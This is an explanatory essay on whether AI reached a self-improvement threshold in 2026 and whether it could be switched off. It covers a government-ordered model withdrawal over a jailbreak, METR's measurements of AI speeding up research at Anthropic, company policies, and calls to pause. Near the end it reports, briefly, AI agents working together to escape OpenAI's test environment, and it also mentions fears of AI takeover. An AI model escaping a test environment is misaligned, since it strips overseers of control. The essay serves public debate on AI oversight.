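Identifying the system to switch off could be hard. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US national security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they had to establish who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

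### The withdrawal of June 2026

A government has already made a company switch off leading AI models, though not for improving themselves. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. He describes this as in effect "a global kill switch".

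The government feared that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, would help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Two weeks later, the government let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Customers got Fable 5 back the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The episode lasted 19 days.

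The episode tested the government's authority. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic then complied with a legal order the same evening, although it thought the order was wrong. The order's legal basis was less certain, and another company might have challenged it in court before complying. Rozenshtein considers the order plausible on its face, but export controls have not traditionally covered people who use American software remotely.

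Stopping the models was easy because Anthropic controlled access to them. Nobody had to search for computers, and the weights could stay on the company's servers. The same order would have done very little to stop a model with public weights because, as Reddie notes, nobody can practically contain weights once they are released.

Detecting the problem went less smoothly. The warning came from a researcher at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, and the two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. They would probably disagree more about self-improvement, which is harder to demonstrate than a jailbreak. Both also wanted the ban to end quickly. Rozenshtein points out that a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. A government that switched off a self-improving system would face the same pressure to turn it back on.

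The order also concerned who could use the models. Its terms, as Anthropic described them, did not prevent the company's American staff from running the models internally or using them to develop new ones, and self-improvement would most likely happen during that internal work. A government could therefore cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to a model in one evening without interrupting the process that Schmidt wants someone ready to stop.

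## Whether the threshold was reached in 2026, and how people responded

Schmidt's proposal requires someone to decide that an AI system is improving itself. He has given several answers to whether this has begun, partly because he kept changing what he meant by self-improvement.

### Schmidt's changing answers

In a talk in April 2025, Schmidt said that AI was writing 10 to 20% of the code in the leading laboratories' research programmes. He called this recursive self-improvement and said that computers were "now doing self-improvement". In his TED talk the same month, he listed recursive self-improvement among the reasons to unplug a system. Taken literally, the two talks meant that people should already be switching off the laboratories' research tools. He can't have wanted that, since he was also asking Congress for much more electricity to run them.

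By December Schmidt had dropped the claim. He told his Harvard audience that AI learning on its own was "not true today", because people still had to tell a data centre to learn. The Harvard Crimson reported that he expected this to change within four years. He said somebody would eventually have to raise a hand and say, "We just went too far." He also said nobody had agreed where that point was, although he had named one himself on television a year earlier.

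Schmidt then spent a week in March 2026 reviewing work on recursive self-improvement, and told the Abundance Summit that it was "not happening yet". According to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026), he said that scientists disagreed about how to achieve it, and that laboratory tests showed it only in "limited cases that are kind of demos". He said that with real recursive self-improvement, someone would tell a system, "Start. Now learn everything, discover things and tell me what you learned," and it would work. On ABC he had called nearly the same instruction "a dangerous point". To confirm that a system had reached the threshold, a developer using this test would have to give it the open-ended goal he had warned about.

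In the same interview, Schmidt described a programmer who writes a specification and a test at seven in the evening, goes to bed, and finds the finished program in the morning. He said this would have taken him ten programmers and six months at Google. His definition of self-improvement became more demanding as AI got better. A year earlier, he had said it was under way because AI was writing a fifth of the code.

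He also described what he calls the San Francisco consensus, the belief among AI developers he knows that self-improvement and then superintelligence will arrive within a few years. In March he said they expected superintelligence in two to three years. In an October interview with Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he seemed to expect slower progress. According to InternetUA, he said that a model given all of mathematics up to 1902 could not discover general relativity, and mentioned expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence in five to ten years. Discovering new physics is a harder test than improving AI, so he could believe the claim about relativity and still think that self-improvement had begun.

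### Three possible thresholds

These statements fit at least three thresholds, and the answer for 2026 depends on which one Schmidt means.

| Possible threshold | Reached by December 2026? | What Schmidt's rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes much of the developers' code | Yes | Serious thought about unplugging from about 2025 |
| AI greatly speeds up research that people direct | Probably, at Anthropic at least | The same, during 2026 |
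| AI runs the whole cycle with almost no direction | No | Nothing yet |

The evidence on code is the clearest but the least useful for judging whether the threshold was reached, because engineers can ship a lot of code without making a model much better. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they had from 2021 to 2025. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an AP story, quotes the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun as saying that people had for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. If that is enough to trigger Schmidt's rule, companies should have been debating a shutdown over ordinary programming assistants, and it is hard to believe he meant that.

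### How much AI was speeding up research

The best evidence on research speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

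METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR estimated that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

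METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

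A doubling may sound modest, but it implies a much larger change in researchers' daily work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) The reasoning has three steps:

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra allows for two to three times.
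2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour still. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

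Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about twelvefold. This seems to fit the model's answer, but it is weaker support than it looks because that answer depends on the model's assumptions. If better methods normally supply two-thirds of progress, the second step gives about six times the labour instead of nine. METR (2026) had also warned, in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that surveys of this kind produce badly calibrated answers.

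If a large speed-up counts as self-improvement, the rule Schmidt gave on ABC applied to Anthropic in 2026, and the company should have thought seriously about unplugging its research models. His TED version was about improvement "which you can't control" and probably did not apply, because people were still supervising the work.

### Whether AI could run the whole cycle

Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. In June, it wrote, "We are not there yet." By September, according to AP, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning it could do most of a given task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision. That month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined work.

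To run the whole cycle, a system would have to work alone for a long time. Schmidt said in October that building a leading model takes about six months, plus two for testing. METR's time horizon is a common measure of how much a model can do alone. It is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

Horizons measured on benchmarks may overstate what the models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. The extrapolated estimates of how long a task models can complete 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap probably arises because real research is messier than benchmark tasks, which usually have answers that a computer can check.

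The full cycle had not started by December 2026, so a rule that set its threshold there did not yet require any action. The weakness of that rule is that a company waiting for full autonomy might first decide whether to unplug its AI after years of accelerating progress. METR's May review faulted Anthropic's argument for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

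### Would the speed-up turn into a jump?

METR's doubling is compatible with very different futures. If progress settles at twice the old pace, three years bring six years' worth of progress, which is fast but steady. If the pace instead doubles each year, from two to four to eight times the old one, the same three years bring fourteen years' worth, and the fourth year alone brings sixteen.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation relies on one year of data from one company, which isn't enough to show whether the acceleration will compound.

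Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues against expecting a sudden takeoff. Thickstun says researchers' attempts to have AI models train better ones have so far brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

The forecasts differ less than the rhetoric does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel, who hosted the debate, had recently moved towards Kokotajlo's view. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecasts superintelligence by 2030, whereas the forecast earlier in the year had been most of a decade away or more.

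Even Erdil's 20% estimate seems ample reason to have a working off switch. The sceptics' doubts are a stronger argument against using it early, because that would give up certain benefits to prevent a jump that might not happen.

### Company thresholds

Anthropic's written threshold is much more exact than any of Schmidt's. Under its July 2026 policy, as Cotra describes it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating that research.

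An exact number did not settle whether the threshold had been reached. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

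By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it had already met it. That is a reasonable reading of METR's figures, but METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold covers capabilities overall. The estimate's confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so either Anthropic or Cotra could be right. Anthropic was also judging its own product, in the weeks before it sold shares to the public.

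OpenAI's policy came closest to Schmidt's rule. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would count self-improvement as "Critical" if a model could fully automate AI research, or if AI produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept this up for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This settles who would stop and for how long, which Schmidt left open, but a fivefold speed-up is far above what METR found at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 had one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and a higher one for AI that can fully automate a research team's work. It relied heavily on tighter security for the model weights, which would make a shutdown easier but would not itself shut anything down.

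### Slowing down, stopping or ruling it out

In June, Anthropic called for preparations that would let developers slow down together. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and asked the industry to start slowing down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea, at least in principle. AP also reported that several AI leaders had joined a call to slow down.

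Amodei wanted antitrust exemptions so that American companies could coordinate, and he wanted outside evaluators inside his own laboratories. This would partly address the problem that a company that stops alone is at a disadvantage, because each company could see whether its American rivals were slowing too. It would not cover China, so Amodei wanted only a limited slowdown. Unlike Schmidt, who still opposed any slowdown in March, Amodei would act before any threshold was reached. That might make people less likely to need to unplug AI, but an endorsement in principle does not commit anyone to slowing down.

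Some critics object to letting AI reach full autonomy at all. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told AP that building it was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". If it were ruled out in advance, nobody would have to spot a dangerous moment as it happens. But regulators would still need to define full autonomy, and a company whose AI leads 26% of its research could move toward it a few percentage points at a time.

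After METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until AI alignment and security are in a much better state. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Unlike Schmidt, he gave a condition for restarting, although people would probably disagree about when developers had met it.

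Gardels, who had interviewed Schmidt for Noema in 2024, took up the older proposal in his September essay. He argued that it was time to ask about pulling the plug, because 1,200 AI agents had worked together in the escape from OpenAI's test environment. He connected this with self-improvement "unguided by the human mind", but agents can break out of a test without designing better AI, so the escape is poor evidence that developers have reached the threshold Schmidt gave on ABC.

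The escape from OpenAI's test better fits Schmidt's other trigger, agents working together in ways people do not understand. By that standard, it came closer to his limit than any of METR's figures on research speed. In the video of the 2024 interview, which Gardels quotes, Schmidt says, "So you know what we should do? Pull the plug," which is firmer than the edited text.
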